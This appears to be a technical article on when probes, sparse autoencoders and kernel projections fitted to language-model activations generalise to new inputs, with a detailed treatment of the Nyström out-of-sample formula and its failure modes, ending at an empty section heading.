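# When probes, dictionaries and projections fitted to a model's activations hold on new inputs

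## What is fitted to activations, and what it means for the fit to hold on new inputs

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets its constants, called weights, so reading the code doesn't explain the outputs. Researchers instead collect the intermediate numbers, called activations, that the network computes for some set of inputs. They fit something simple to these numbers, such as a flat dividing boundary or a two-dimensional map, and interpret the result. They then apply it to inputs outside that set, for instance to flag a harmful request or a false medical answer, and this extrapolation sometimes fails.

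### From a list of prompts to a fitting set

A language model splits its input text, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to every list. Attention computes part of the update, using information from other positions in the text, and a small network that works on each position separately computes the rest. The list at one token position after one layer is an *activation*, written h below. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore yields 1,600 activations.

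A *fitting set* is the fixed collection of activations to which a probe, dictionary or projection is fitted. To build one, a researcher needs prompts and a rule for which layers and positions to keep. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) wanted to detect wrong medical answers. They took 500 exam questions, paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and asked the model whether each answer was medically correct, yes or no. They kept the activation at the last token of the question, at every second layer. They used 400 of the 500 questions for fitting, which gave 800 activations per layer, half labeled "correct" and half "incorrect".

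### Probes, projections and sparse autoencoders

Anything that researchers fit to activations in order to interpret them is a *readout* in what follows. There are three common kinds.

A *probe* predicts a label from an activation. The linear version has one weight for each number in the activation, collected in a vector w, and an offset b:

predicted label = sign(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The boundary between the two labels is flat and perpendicular to w. Mishra and colleagues fitted w by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities match the labels as well as possible. They also tried a cruder method, which sets w to the average "correct" activation minus the average "incorrect" one and puts the boundary halfway between the averages. The two methods did about equally well.

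Success on the fitting set itself means very little for a probe like this. With 800 points in 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will separate almost any labelling of the points perfectly, including a random one. (As a check, Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe on shuffled labels.)

A *projection* needs no labels. It replaces the thousands of numbers in h with a handful of coordinates:

coordinates = Uᵀh

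Each column of U is a direction, and each coordinate measures how far h extends along one of these directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard example, first subtracts the average of the fitting set and then picks perpendicular directions along which the fitting set varies most. The directions therefore depend on the fitting inputs as well as on the model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) starts its critique from this point. If the fitting set hardly varies along some direction, PCA drops it, even if new inputs vary a lot along it.

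The third kind of readout exists because of *superposition*, the storing of more concepts than the activation has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When many features were active at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more of them, but they interfered with each other. If five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, for example, a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. PCA cannot separate the overlapping features, because it never finds more directions than there are dimensions. A probe may fail too, because, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a model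 can store a concept as a direction even when no linear formula can recover the concept.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo the overlap by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned *dictionary*. It works in two steps, in a form close to the one in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026):

z = f(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line, the *encoder*, produces a code z with one entry per dictionary direction. The function f sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. The second line, the *decoder*, adds up the active directions, which are columns of D, to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets b and c to bring ĥ close to h across the fitting set while few entries of z are active. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an SAE with 65,536 directions for the 4,096-number activations at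 layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE's fitting set came from a public collection of a million chat conversations. After training, a person gives each direction a meaning, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

### Ways in which an input can be new

New data are *out-of-sample* when they come from the same distribution as the fitting set, like the 100 exam questions that Mishra and colleagues held back. They kept both answers to a question on the same side of the split so that the probe was never tested on a question whose other answer it had been fitted to. Data are *out-of-distribution* when they come from a different distribution, and it matters what has changed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in p(x), how often different inputs occur, from a change in p(y|x), how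 the label depends on the input. New combinations of familiar concepts should be considered separately.

Inputs in use may differ from those in the fitting set. Suppose the fitting set contains "A 54-year-old man presents with crushing substernal chest pain", and a user types "my dad's chest has been killing him since lunch lol, what is it". The wording differs, but the medical problem and the correct answer are the same. Mishra and colleagues measured the effect of such changes using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect). Across four models, rewriting the questions in other styles lowered AUROC by about 0.10 on average. Moving to medical specialties absent from the fitting set lowered it by only about 0.03. Moving to other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 for one and 0.21 for another.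 The drop for style may be slightly understated, because they chose the best layer for each style using that style's own test questions, but kept the layer fixed when they changed the exam. Length can matter too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

**The label relates differently to the activation.** If alarming words mostly occurred with real harm in the fitting set, a harm probe may have learned to detect those words instead of harm. It could then flag "How do I kill a Python process?", which sounds violent but is harmless. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found harm probes that flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful, even though the fitting prompts had included harmless ones with alarming words. Similarly,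 Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some probes for true statements fail on negated ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result as a reason to prioritize performance on new distributions over performance on familiar data.

In these cases the definitions of harm and truth stay the same, and so does the correct label for each full prompt, but the relation between that label and the number the probe computes, w·h + b, changes. A shift that seems to change only the inputs can therefore change this relation too, and we can't tell from the prompts alone whether it has. Sometimes the labels are in fact redefined, for instance when a company changes its policy on which requests to refuse. The same activation then needs a different label, and no readout fitted to the old labels can supply it.

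**Familiar concepts combine in a new way.** Barin-Pacela and colleagues fit on inputs that combine concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, then test on inputs that combine 1 and 3. For example, the fitting set might contain cookery questions in French ("Comment faire une béchamel ?") and angry English messages about cookery ("Your recipe ruined my dinner"). The test prompt might then be an angry French message about a cancelled train, since French and anger each appear in the fitting set but never together.

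A small example shows how this can make a probe fail. Suppose a two-dimensional activation stores French, cookery and anger along three directions of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others, and every active concept has strength 1. A probe for French, fitted by subtracting averages as above, separates the fitting set perfectly, scoring French cookery prompts +1.5 and angry cookery prompts −1.5. The angry French prompt scores exactly 0, which is on the boundary, so the probe cannot classify it even though it is plainly French. A probe along the direction for French would have been right on all three, but the fitting set gives no reason to prefer it.

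### What "holds" can mean

People who say that a readout "generalises" may have any of three claims in mind.

One is *refit agreement*, which means the readout puts the new point where it would have landed if it had been in the fitting set. This is the natural standard for maps, which have no labels to get right. Bengio, Paiement and colleagues tested it in *Out-of-Sample Extensions for LLE, Isomap, MDS, Eigenmaps, and Spectral Clustering*. They left out one face image at a time, placed it on a map fitted to the others, and measured the distance to its position on a map fitted with it included. Comparing separately fitted maps takes some care, because the axes can rotate between fits without changing how the points are arranged.

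Another is *label accuracy*: the readout still predicts the property it was meant to predict. The AUROC figures above measure this.

The last is *faithfulness*, which means the readout still describes what the model computes. Friedman and colleagues tested this in small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. They reduced some of a model's internal vectors to a few dimensions, put the reduced vectors back into the model, and compared its predictions with the original's. Four dimensions were enough to make the predictions almost identical on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions diverged from it.

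One of these claims can hold when another fails. Suppose a researcher fits a two-dimensional PCA map to the activations of 10,000 affirmative statements, and the true ones fall on the left and the false ones on the right. A new false statement, "Paris is not in France", lands on the left. Refitting with this extra point would barely move the axes, so refit agreement is excellent, but a person who uses the map to judge truth would wrongly conclude that the statement is true.

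A probe can also predict labels accurately without being faithful. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed pairs of numbers through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the original pair almost perfectly, though its success could not be evidence of anything the network had learned. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a probe on a trained model can likewise succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses that other experiments must then confirm.

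A probe that perfectly tracks what the model treats as true can still fail to detect the model's errors. If the model has a medical fact wrong, the probe will mark the wrong answer as correct. A claim that a readout carries over to new inputs therefore needs to state what the readout still does there, such as track what the model treats as true or detect its errors, because a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

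### Readouts that always answer, and maps that cover only the fitting set

Once fitted, linear probes, PCA and SAEs are formulas in the activation h that return a result for any vector of the right length, even pure noise or an activation from a language absent from the fitting set. The result doesn't show whether the input resembles the fitting data. A probe's score can even grow as an activation moves away from the fitting set, because w·h has no upper limit, so the probe can appear confident on an unfamiliar input.

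SAEs and projections can both reconstruct the activation from their output, so the difference between the reconstruction and the original can be measured. The single number from a probe does not allow this check. *At the Edge of Understanding* finds that out-of-distribution inputs take more dictionary directions to describe and often have a larger reconstruction error. The error is not always larger, though, and a small error does not show that the active directions still mean what their names suggest.

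Some popular projection methods give no formula to apply to new inputs. t-SNE, which draws many of the two-dimensional cluster plots in the literature, fits the positions of the points themselves, moving them until neighbours in the original data are neighbours in the plot. This defines no explicit mapping from the original space to the plot (Poličar, Stražar and Zupan, 2024, *openTSNE*). To add a new point, the openTSNE software holds the old positions fixed and runs a new optimisation to place it.

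Laplacian eigenmaps have the same limitation for a different reason. The method scores the similarity of every pair of points in the fitting set, arranges the scores in a table with one row per point, and computes certain eigenvectors of a matrix built from that table. Each eigenvector has one entry per fitting point, which is the point's coordinate along that dimension. A new activation has no row in the table, so it has no coordinates. The researcher can recompute everything with the new point included or use the Nyström formula, which computes each missing coordinate as a weighted sum of the fitting points' coordinates.

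## Placing a new activation in a kernel embedding with the Nyström formula

Laplacian eigenmaps, multidimensional scaling (MDS), Isomap, locally linear embedding (LLE) and spectral clustering are called spectral methods because they all place points using the eigenvectors of a similarity table. Most of them suit data that lie along a curved surface, where the straight directions of PCA would put distant parts of the surface close together. The eigenvectors have entries only for the fitting points, so none of these methods gives coordinates to a new point. Since all five use eigenvectors, Bengio and colleagues could extend them to new points with one formula, which they borrowed from numerical methods for integral equations.

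### The recipe behind the five methods

The fitting set contains n points, x₁ to xₙ, and x is a new point. A kernel K is a function that scores the similarity of two points, which may be activations, images or anything else it can compare. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, gives identical points a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between two points grows. The methods share four steps.

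1. Score every pair of fitting points and write the scores in a table M with n rows and n columns.
2. Normalise the table.
3. Find the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list v of n numbers that M merely rescales: multiplying M by v gives λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue.
4. Read off the coordinates. Entry i of the first eigenvector is the first coordinate of point i, entry i of the second eigenvector is its second coordinate, and so on. (MDS and Isomap also multiply each coordinate by √λ.)

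The methods differ in the first two steps.

| Method | Scores in the table | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| MDS | Squared distances | Double centring |
| Isomap | Squared lengths of the shortest paths that hop between neighbouring points | Double centring |
| Laplacian eigenmaps, spectral clustering | Gaussian kernel, or 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise | Divide each score by the square root of (its row sum × its column sum) |
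| LLE | Combinations of the weights that rebuild each point from its neighbours | Subtract the table from a multiple of the identity matrix |

Double centring subtracts the row average and the column average from each squared distance, adds back the overall average and multiplies by −1/2, which turns distances into dot products. Spectral clustering also runs an ordinary clustering algorithm to group the points by their new coordinates.

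Recomputing everything for each new point is slow. With 10,000 activations, the table holds 100 million scores, and the time for a full eigenvector calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of activations. Recomputing would also move all the old points slightly.

### From eigenvectors to a function of any input

The way out is to look at a single row of the eigenvector equation. For point i it reads

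Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) vⱼ = λ vᵢ

Dividing by λ gives

vᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) vⱼ

So each fitting point's coordinate is already a weighted sum of all the fitting points' coordinates, and the weights are similarities divided by λ. On the right-hand side, xᵢ appears only inside K, and we can evaluate K at any point. Replacing xᵢ by x gives the Nyström formula for the k-th coordinate, where vₖᵢ is entry i of the k-th eigenvector:

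yₖ(x) = (1/λₖ) Σᵢ vₖᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

At a point used for fitting, the formula returns the original coordinate exactly. *Neural Latent Gaussian Process for 3D reconstruction of Mouse Brain Lipids* (2026), which applies the extension to brain tissue, interprets the division by λₖ as undoing a shrinkage, since averaging over neighbours shrinks each pattern in the data by a known factor. When λₖ is small, the division also magnifies any error in the similarities, so later coordinates are less reliable than the first few.

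So far this is only a substitution that happens to work at the fitting points. Bengio, Delalleau and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Eigenfunctions Links Spectral Embedding and Kernel PCA*, explain what the resulting function estimates. Consider an operation Gₙ that takes any function f and returns its similarity-weighted average over the fitting set:

(Gₙ f)(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

When f is yₖ, the right-hand side becomes (1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) vₖᵢ, because yₖ equals vₖᵢ at each fitting point xᵢ. This sum equals (λₖ/n) yₖ(x), so Gₙ multiplies yₖ by λₖ/n at every x, not just at the fitting points. This makes yₖ an *eigenfunction* of Gₙ, the counterpart of an eigenvector for functions.

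Now let the fitting set grow, with points drawn at random from a density p. The average over fitting points turns into an average over the whole distribution:

(G f)(x) = ∫ K(x, x′) f(x′) p(x′) dx′

The Nyström formula estimates the eigenfunctions of G, which depend on p but not on the particular points drawn. If one researcher fits a map to activations from chat messages and another uses the same kernel to fit one to activations from computer code, the two maps will generally estimate different functions. Collecting more data of the same two kinds won't remove this difference.

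Many functions besides the Nyström extension pass through the fitting points' coordinates. *Mathematical Analysis on Out-of-Sample Extensions* (Wang, 2018) proves that the Nyström extension has the smallest norm of any such function in the space the kernel generates. For a Gaussian kernel, this roughly means it is the smoothest. That is a reasonable default, but the true eigenfunction may not be that smooth. Bengio and colleagues themselves suggest that a neural network might estimate the eigenfunctions equally well, even if it slightly missed the fitting points' coordinates.

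**Normalising the new scores.** The K in the formula is the normalised score, so the normalisation has to work for a new point too. For Laplacian eigenmaps, Bengio and colleagues use

K(x, xᵢ) = S(x, xᵢ) / (n √(a(x) a(xᵢ)))

where S is the raw similarity and a(·) is a point's average raw similarity to the fitting set. Both averages run over the fitting set only, so the position of x doesn't depend on any other new point. For Isomap, similarly, the shortest path from x to a fitting point may hop only through fitting points.

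*Laplacian-Based Dimensionality Reduction Including Spectral Clustering, Laplacian Eigenmap, Locality Preserving Projection* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) computes a(xᵢ) over the batch of new points instead of the fitting set. Wang adds the new points' similarities to the fitting points' totals. Under either rule, an activation's place on the map can change with the other prompts in its batch. With a batch of one, the first rule reduces a(xᵢ) to S(x, xᵢ), and the normalised score becomes proportional to the square root of the similarity, which is a different kernel from the one used to build the map. Anyone who places activations one at a time should compute both averages over the fitting set.

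### Two fitting points on a line

A fitting set of two points is small enough to check by hand. Put them at 0 and 1, use the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance, and skip the normalisation. Each point has similarity 1 to itself and 0.607 to the other, so the table is

M = [1, 0.607; 0.607, 1]

Its eigenvalues are 1.607 and 0.393. The eigenvectors are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), so the point at 0 gets the coordinates (0.707, 0.707) and the point at 1 gets (0.707, −0.707).

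Place a new point at x = 0.5. Its similarity to each fitting point is exp(−0.125), or 0.882, and the two similarities add up to 1.765. The formula gives

y₁(0.5) = 0.707 × 1.765 / 1.607 = 0.777

y₂(0.5) = 0.707 × (0.882 − 0.882) / 0.393 = 0

The second coordinate behaves like a position along the line, and the new point lands halfway between the two fitting points. The first coordinate depends on the total similarity to the fitting set. The new point's value is higher than the fitting points' 0.707 because it is closer to both of them than they are to each other.

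The raw coordinates from this placement can't be compared with those from a refit on all three points, because an eigenvector has length 1 however many entries it has. Multiplying by √λ, as MDS does, makes them comparable. On the first axis, the Nyström placement then has the two outer points at 0.896 and the midpoint at 0.985, while the refit has them at 0.894 and 0.994. The second coordinates don't change.

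### Placing a point by least squares, and why LLE fits poorly

There is another route to the same formula, which doesn't require a growing fitting set. The coordinates of the fitting points are a compressed record of the table M: multiplying two points' coordinates together axis by axis, weighting each product by λₖ and adding up gives back an approximation of their similarity. It is the best approximation that m axes allow, in squared error. For a new point it is natural to apply the same criterion and choose the coordinates that best reproduce its similarities to the fitting set. This means minimising

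Σᵢ ( K(x, xᵢ) − Σₖ λₖ yₖ(x) vₖᵢ )²

The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each axis. Bengio and colleagues show that the Nyström formula gives the solution. The solution for one axis doesn't depend on how many other axes the researcher keeps.

The criterion does not include the new point's similarity to itself. In the two-point example, the coordinates (0.777, 0) exactly reproduce the midpoint's similarity of 0.882 to each point, but they give it a similarity to itself of 1.607 × 0.777² = 0.970, when the true value is 1.

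The Nyström formula needs a kernel value between the new point and each old one, and locally linear embedding (LLE) doesn't define one. LLE finds the weights that best rebuild each point from its nearest neighbours, then looks for low-dimensional coordinates that the same weights rebuild just as well. With the weights in a matrix W, the coordinates come from the eigenvectors of (I − W)ᵀ(I − W) with the smallest eigenvalues. Subtracting this matrix from μI, where μ is a large enough number, reverses the order of the eigenvectors, so LLE can formally be treated as taking the top eigenvectors of a kernel matrix. But the entries of that matrix have no clear meaning as distances or dot products that we could compute for a new point.

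For LLE, Saul and Roweis had already proposed a practical method, which finds the weights that rebuild x from its neighbours in the fitting set and applies them to the neighbours' coordinates. This resembles the Nyström formula without the division by λₖ. Bengio and colleagues constructed a kernel for which the Nyström formula approaches this result as the parameter μ grows. Changing μ moves new points but not the fitting points. Bengio and colleagues also note that smoother kernels could take the same values on the fitting set and give other extensions, and they leave open which generalises best. Where LLE places a new point therefore depends partly on a choice that the fitting set can't determine.

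### With a linear kernel the formula is PCA

Subtract the average of the fitting set from every activation and use the plain dot product as the kernel, K(a, b) = a·b. Define a direction for each eigenvector by adding up the fitting activations:

uₖ = (1/√λₖ) Σᵢ vₖᵢ xᵢ

These are the principal directions of PCA. The PCA coordinate of a new activation is then

uₖ·x = (1/√λₖ) Σᵢ vₖᵢ (xᵢ·x) = √λₖ yₖ(x)

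which is the Nyström coordinate with the scaling that MDS uses. The same algebra links the formula to kernel PCA, which runs PCA on a transformed version of the data, as long as the kernel can't produce negative eigenvalues. (Isomap generally does produce some. The Nyström formula still applies there, but the link to kernel PCA breaks.)

With a linear kernel, the sum over fitting points reduces to a single direction. For Llama 3.1 8B this is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the researcher can discard the fitting set after computing it. A Gaussian kernel doesn't allow this reduction, so the researcher has to keep all n fitting activations and compute n similarities for each new one.

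A linear projection therefore extends to every input without approximation. uₖ·x is exactly the component of x along uₖ, whether or not x resembles anything in the fitting set. Ghojogh and colleagues write the reconstruction of a new point as UUᵀx, so the error is the omitted part, x − UUᵀx. This part can be large even when PCA keeps every direction it finds. The 800 activations that Mishra and colleagues took from medical exam questions span at most 799 dimensions after centring, so PCA on them would discard whatever part of a new activation lies in the remaining 3,297 or more.

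Wang shows that if the researcher keeps all the axes, the Nyström placement matches a joint refit, apart from a rotation, exactly when the new points add no new dimension to the space that the kernel generates. With a linear kernel, this happens whenever the new activations lie within the span of the fitting set, though a refit could still tilt the leading directions, which would show in a two-dimensional plot. With a Gaussian kernel, every distinct point adds a dimension, so the match is never exact. The 0.030 missing from the midpoint's similarity to itself comes from that extra dimension. For nonlinear maps, the practical question is therefore how large the error is.

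### Landmark Isomap

In *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, de Silva and Tenenbaum used a version of the formula to run Isomap on data sets too large for a full table of pairwise distances. They ran MDS on a small number of landmark points, then located every other point from its distances to the landmarks, which they compare to finding a position by GPS. Bengio and colleagues later proved that this location rule is the Nyström formula with the Isomap kernel.

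If the distances fit perfectly into a flat space of k dimensions, k + 1 landmarks are enough to recover all the positions without error, provided that the landmarks don't all lie in a smaller flat subspace. A two-dimensional map, for example, needs three landmarks that are not on one line. De Silva and Tenenbaum tested the method on 2,000 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat rectangle rolled up in three dimensions. With as few as 4 random landmarks, the map stayed close to the one from ordinary Isomap. When they deliberately chose 3 landmarks close to a line, the map was distorted. They recommend using a few more landmarks than the minimum because Isomap's distances are always slightly noisy.

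The result is impressive but gives limited evidence about new data, because the shortest paths used the other 1,996 points as intermediate points, even though the eigenvector calculation left them out. A fitting set of only 4 points would have had no usable paths. For someone with a million activations, landmarks make the eigenvector step computationally practical, but the neighbourhood graph still needs dense data.

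### The error on held-back face images

Bengio and colleagues measured the formula's error on 698 synthetic images of faces. Each image consists of 4,096 numbers, the same length as a Llama 3.1 8B activation. Each method mapped the images to two dimensions. For each image, they used a leave-one-out test to measure the distance between the formula's placement and the refitted position.

The units of the map are arbitrary, so such a distance is hard to interpret without a reference distance. To get one, they measured how far the map moves when the fitting set changes slightly. They set aside two equal groups of images, R1 and R2, and called the rest F. They fitted one map to F and R1 together and another to F and R2 together, aligned the two maps, and measured how far the images in F had moved. This movement comes only from exchanging some images for others of the same kind. They repeated the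 procedure with groups of different sizes to measure how the movement grows with the share of images exchanged.

In most cases the formula's error was no larger than the movement caused by exchanging 1 to 4 percent of the images, or about 7 to 28 of the 698. The longer 2004 paper gives a figure of around 2 percent. Results were similar for MDS, Isomap, LLE and spectral clustering, and on two other data sets. If anything, the comparison slightly overstates the formula's relative error, because the alignment removes some of the movement between the two maps, while the held-back images got no such correction. A researcher who would trust the map after exchanging a few percent of the fitting set has about as much reason to trust a Nyström placement on it.

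However, the held-back images and the images exchanged between the two maps came from the same collection of 698 pictures as the images used for fitting. For activations, the result supports placing a new exam question on a map of exam questions, but it gives no evidence about placing a casual chat message on that map. A Gaussian-kernel placement can be badly wrong far from the fitting points. Leaving out one activation at a time could make the test even easier, because other activations from the same prompt would often remain in the fitting set, so holding out whole prompts comes closer to real use.

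### What the limit theorems prove

An experiment on 698 images can't show whether the coordinates converge as the fitting set grows. Several theorems address this question, but activations only partly satisfy their assumptions.

Bengio and colleagues prove in the 2004 paper that if the kernel is bounded and the Nyström functions converge as n grows, their limits are eigenfunctions of G. Whether they converge depends on the normalisation. *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008) proves that normalised spectral clustering converges under very general conditions, while the unnormalised version needs strong extra assumptions that real data don't always satisfy. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) gives an example where, for some widths of the Gaussian kernel, the unnormalised eigenvectors approach spikes that are close to zero everywhere except at a single point. An axis like this separates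 one activation from the rest but carries no information about the others, so normalising is safer.

*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) includes a convergence theorem for Nyström-extended eigenvectors when the fitting points are drawn at random. *First-order asymptotic expansions for spectral convergence of normalized graph Laplacians* (Bae and Polonik, 2026) gives one of the most recent results on how fast such convergence happens, assuming that the points are independent and uniformly spread over a closed surface of dimension d and that the kernel is Gaussian. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error in the eigenvalues shrinks like n^(−2/(d+6)), with similar behaviour for the eigenvectors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many points on a two-dimensional surface and 256 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. The best rate others have established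 for this general setting is somewhat faster, n^(−2/(d+4)), but it also slows sharply as d grows.

Bae and Polonik themselves call uniform sampling unrealistic, and activations from neighbouring tokens of one prompt are not independent. Their theorem compares the eigenvectors with the limit only at the fitting points, so it doesn't cover new points. It does cover repeated eigenvalues, which many earlier theorems exclude. On a circle, every nonzero eigenvalue occurs twice, and the two matching axes can rotate from one fit to the next, although the plane they span is stable. Anyone comparing two maps of activations should therefore compare axes with nearly equal eigenvalues as a group.

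In *Limit theorems for out-of-sample extensions of the adjacency and Laplacian spectral embeddings*, Levin, Roosta and colleagues (2019) study networks in which every vertex has a hidden position, and two vertices are linked with a probability equal to the dot product of their positions. The embedding estimates these positions from the links. Following Bengio and colleagues, they place a new vertex by least squares from its links to the n old vertices. They prove that the error is at most of order n^(−1/2) log n, the same rate that a full refit would achieve. They also prove a central limit theorem, which shows that the error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution whose spread they can calculate. In simulations with 50, 100 and 500 vertices, this distribution already described the errors reasonably well at 100, apart from a few gross outliers.

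This theorem is the strongest theoretical support for extending a map instead of refitting it, but two assumptions limit how far it applies to activations. It assumes that the links are independent random events once the hidden positions are fixed, whereas a kernel computes its similarities exactly from the activations, so the theorem applies to kernel maps only by analogy. It also assumes that the new vertex's hidden position lies within the range of the distribution that produced the old ones.

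## Recognising when a Nyström placement cannot be trusted

The Nyström formula returns coordinates for any activation, and wrong coordinates often look ordinary. They can be wrong because an eigenvalue is small, the new activation is far from the fitting set, the kernel width is unsuitable, or the mix of inputs has changed. A researcher can usually detect the problem from numbers the formula already uses.

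No published study appears to apply the results below to language-model activations. The evidence comes from theorems, small synthetic examples and fields such as climate science and molecular simulation. It suggests which failures to expect on activations, but not how often they occur.

### Small eigenvalues amplify errors

The formula calculates the coordinate by dividing an eigenvector-weighted sum of similarities by the eigenvalue λₖ. Suppose the similarities are slightly wrong, for instance because the software rounded the activations when it saved them, and let e be the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The eigenvector has length 1, so the weighted sum can be wrong by up to e, and the coordinate by up to e/λₖ.

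In the earlier example, with fitting points at 0 and 1, the second eigenvalue was 0.393. An error of 0.01 in one similarity then moves a new point by a negligible 0.018 along the second axis. If the fitting points are only 0.1 apart, their similarity rises to 0.995 and the second eigenvalue falls to 0.005. The same error then moves the new point by 1.42, which is the whole distance between the two fitting points on that axis.

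This danger is visible in the eigenvalues before anyone places a new point. Every kernel map of a large data set has some axes that it can't extend reliably, because the eigenvalues fall towards zero. *Geometric harmonics* (Coifman and Lafon, 2006), named after the extended eigenvectors, therefore keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is at least δ times the largest. The paper shows that the condition number of the extension, which limits how much a relative error can grow, is then at most 1/δ. With δ = 0.01, relative errors grow at most a hundredfold.

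The cutoff also limits what else a researcher can extend. Suppose each fitting activation has a harm score, and the researcher wants to estimate the score of a new one. The list of scores, f, is a weighted sum of all the eigenvectors, and the method extends only the part that uses the kept ones. Coifman and Lafon call f (η, δ)-extendable if this part accounts for nearly all of f:

Σₖ (f·vₖ)² ≥ (1 − η) ‖f‖², summing over the k with λₖ ≥ δ λ_max

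With η = 0.05, the kept eigenvectors have to account for at least 95% of the squared length of f. If they account for only 60%, the formula extends a smoothed version of the scores that is wrong even at the fitting points. The test takes little compute and is worth running, but it uses only the fitting set, so passing it doesn't show how far from the data the extension holds.

Dropping eigenvectors can also affect some points more than others. In diffusion maps, which are closely related to Laplacian eigenmaps, it generally causes larger errors at points in sparse regions, as Fanuel, Aspeel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Positive semi-definite embedding for dimensionality reduction and out-of-sample extensions*. The average error can therefore be low even when the fit is poor for a rare kind of prompt.

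### What happens to a distant point

With the fitting points still at 0 and 1, a new point at x = 5 has similarities to them of 0.0000037 and 0.00034, and the plain formula places it at (0.0001, −0.0006). The formula places any sufficiently distant point near the origin, because it adds up numbers that are almost zero. The midpoint between the fitting points also has a second coordinate of 0, so on a plot of the second axis alone, the point at 5 would appear to lie between the fitting points, when it is well outside them. The first coordinate separates the two cases, since it is 0.777 for the midpoint and 0.0001 for the distant point. With the normalisation that Laplacian eigenmaps use, the distant point is still near the origin, at (0.010, −0.041).

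Diffusion maps behave very differently. They divide each similarity by the sum of its row, so that a point's weights on the fitting set add up to 1. In the form that Long and Ferguson (2017), in *Landmark Diffusion Maps (L-dMaps)*, use, the extension is

yₖ(x) = (1/λₖ) Σᵢ vₖᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

The first axis is now constant, so it carries no information. On the second axis, the fitting points at 0 and 1 have coordinates 1 and −1, and the eigenvalue is 0.245. The new point at 5 is 90 times as similar to the fitting point at 1 as to the one at 0, so the nearer point gets 98.9% of the weight. The weighted average of the coordinates is −0.978, and dividing by 0.245 gives −3.99.

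The formula overshoots because it corrects for shrinkage that barely occurs at distant points. At the fitting point with coordinate 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so averaging shrinks the coordinate to 0.245, and dividing by 0.245 restores it. For a distant point, nearly all the weight falls on one neighbour, so averaging causes almost no shrinkage, but the formula still divides by 0.245. The result levels off at −4.08 as the point moves farther away, so points at 5 and 50 land in almost the same place.

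A coordinate far outside the range of the fitting set is a useful warning, but it appears only when the eigenvalue is small. With an eigenvalue of 0.98, the distant point would land at about −1.02, almost on top of its nearest neighbour. Mishne, Shaham and colleagues (2015), in *Diffusion Nets*, describe this outcome, in which the extension copies the coordinates of the nearest fitting point. They add that if all the similarities round to zero, the new point lands at the origin. (In double-precision arithmetic, the kernel in this example rounds to zero at a distance of about 39.) They also warn that most extension methods implicitly assume that new data resemble the fitting data, and that coordinates for outliers can cause errors in whatever task uses them.

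The total similarity before normalisation is a better sign, and the formula already computes it. It is 1.607 at each fitting point, 1.765 at the midpoint and 0.00034 at x = 5. Activations can easily end up this far from the fitting points, because small differences add up over many dimensions. A shift of 0.1 in each of the 4,096 numbers of a Llama 3.1 8B activation moves it a distance of 6.4.

One response is to let the kernel widen where data are sparse. Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) do this in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* by rescaling each distance by the local spacing of the fitting points. They fitted a function on points near a circle and extended it to the whole plane. Far from the circle, the standard diffusion-map kernel extrapolated poorly, while theirs gave roughly the value at the nearest point on the circle. They call the behaviour far from the data an open research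 area. For interpretability, this smoothness has a drawback as well as a benefit, because an unfamiliar kind of activation would get the coordinates of a familiar one and no longer stand out on the map.

### Kernel width and fine detail

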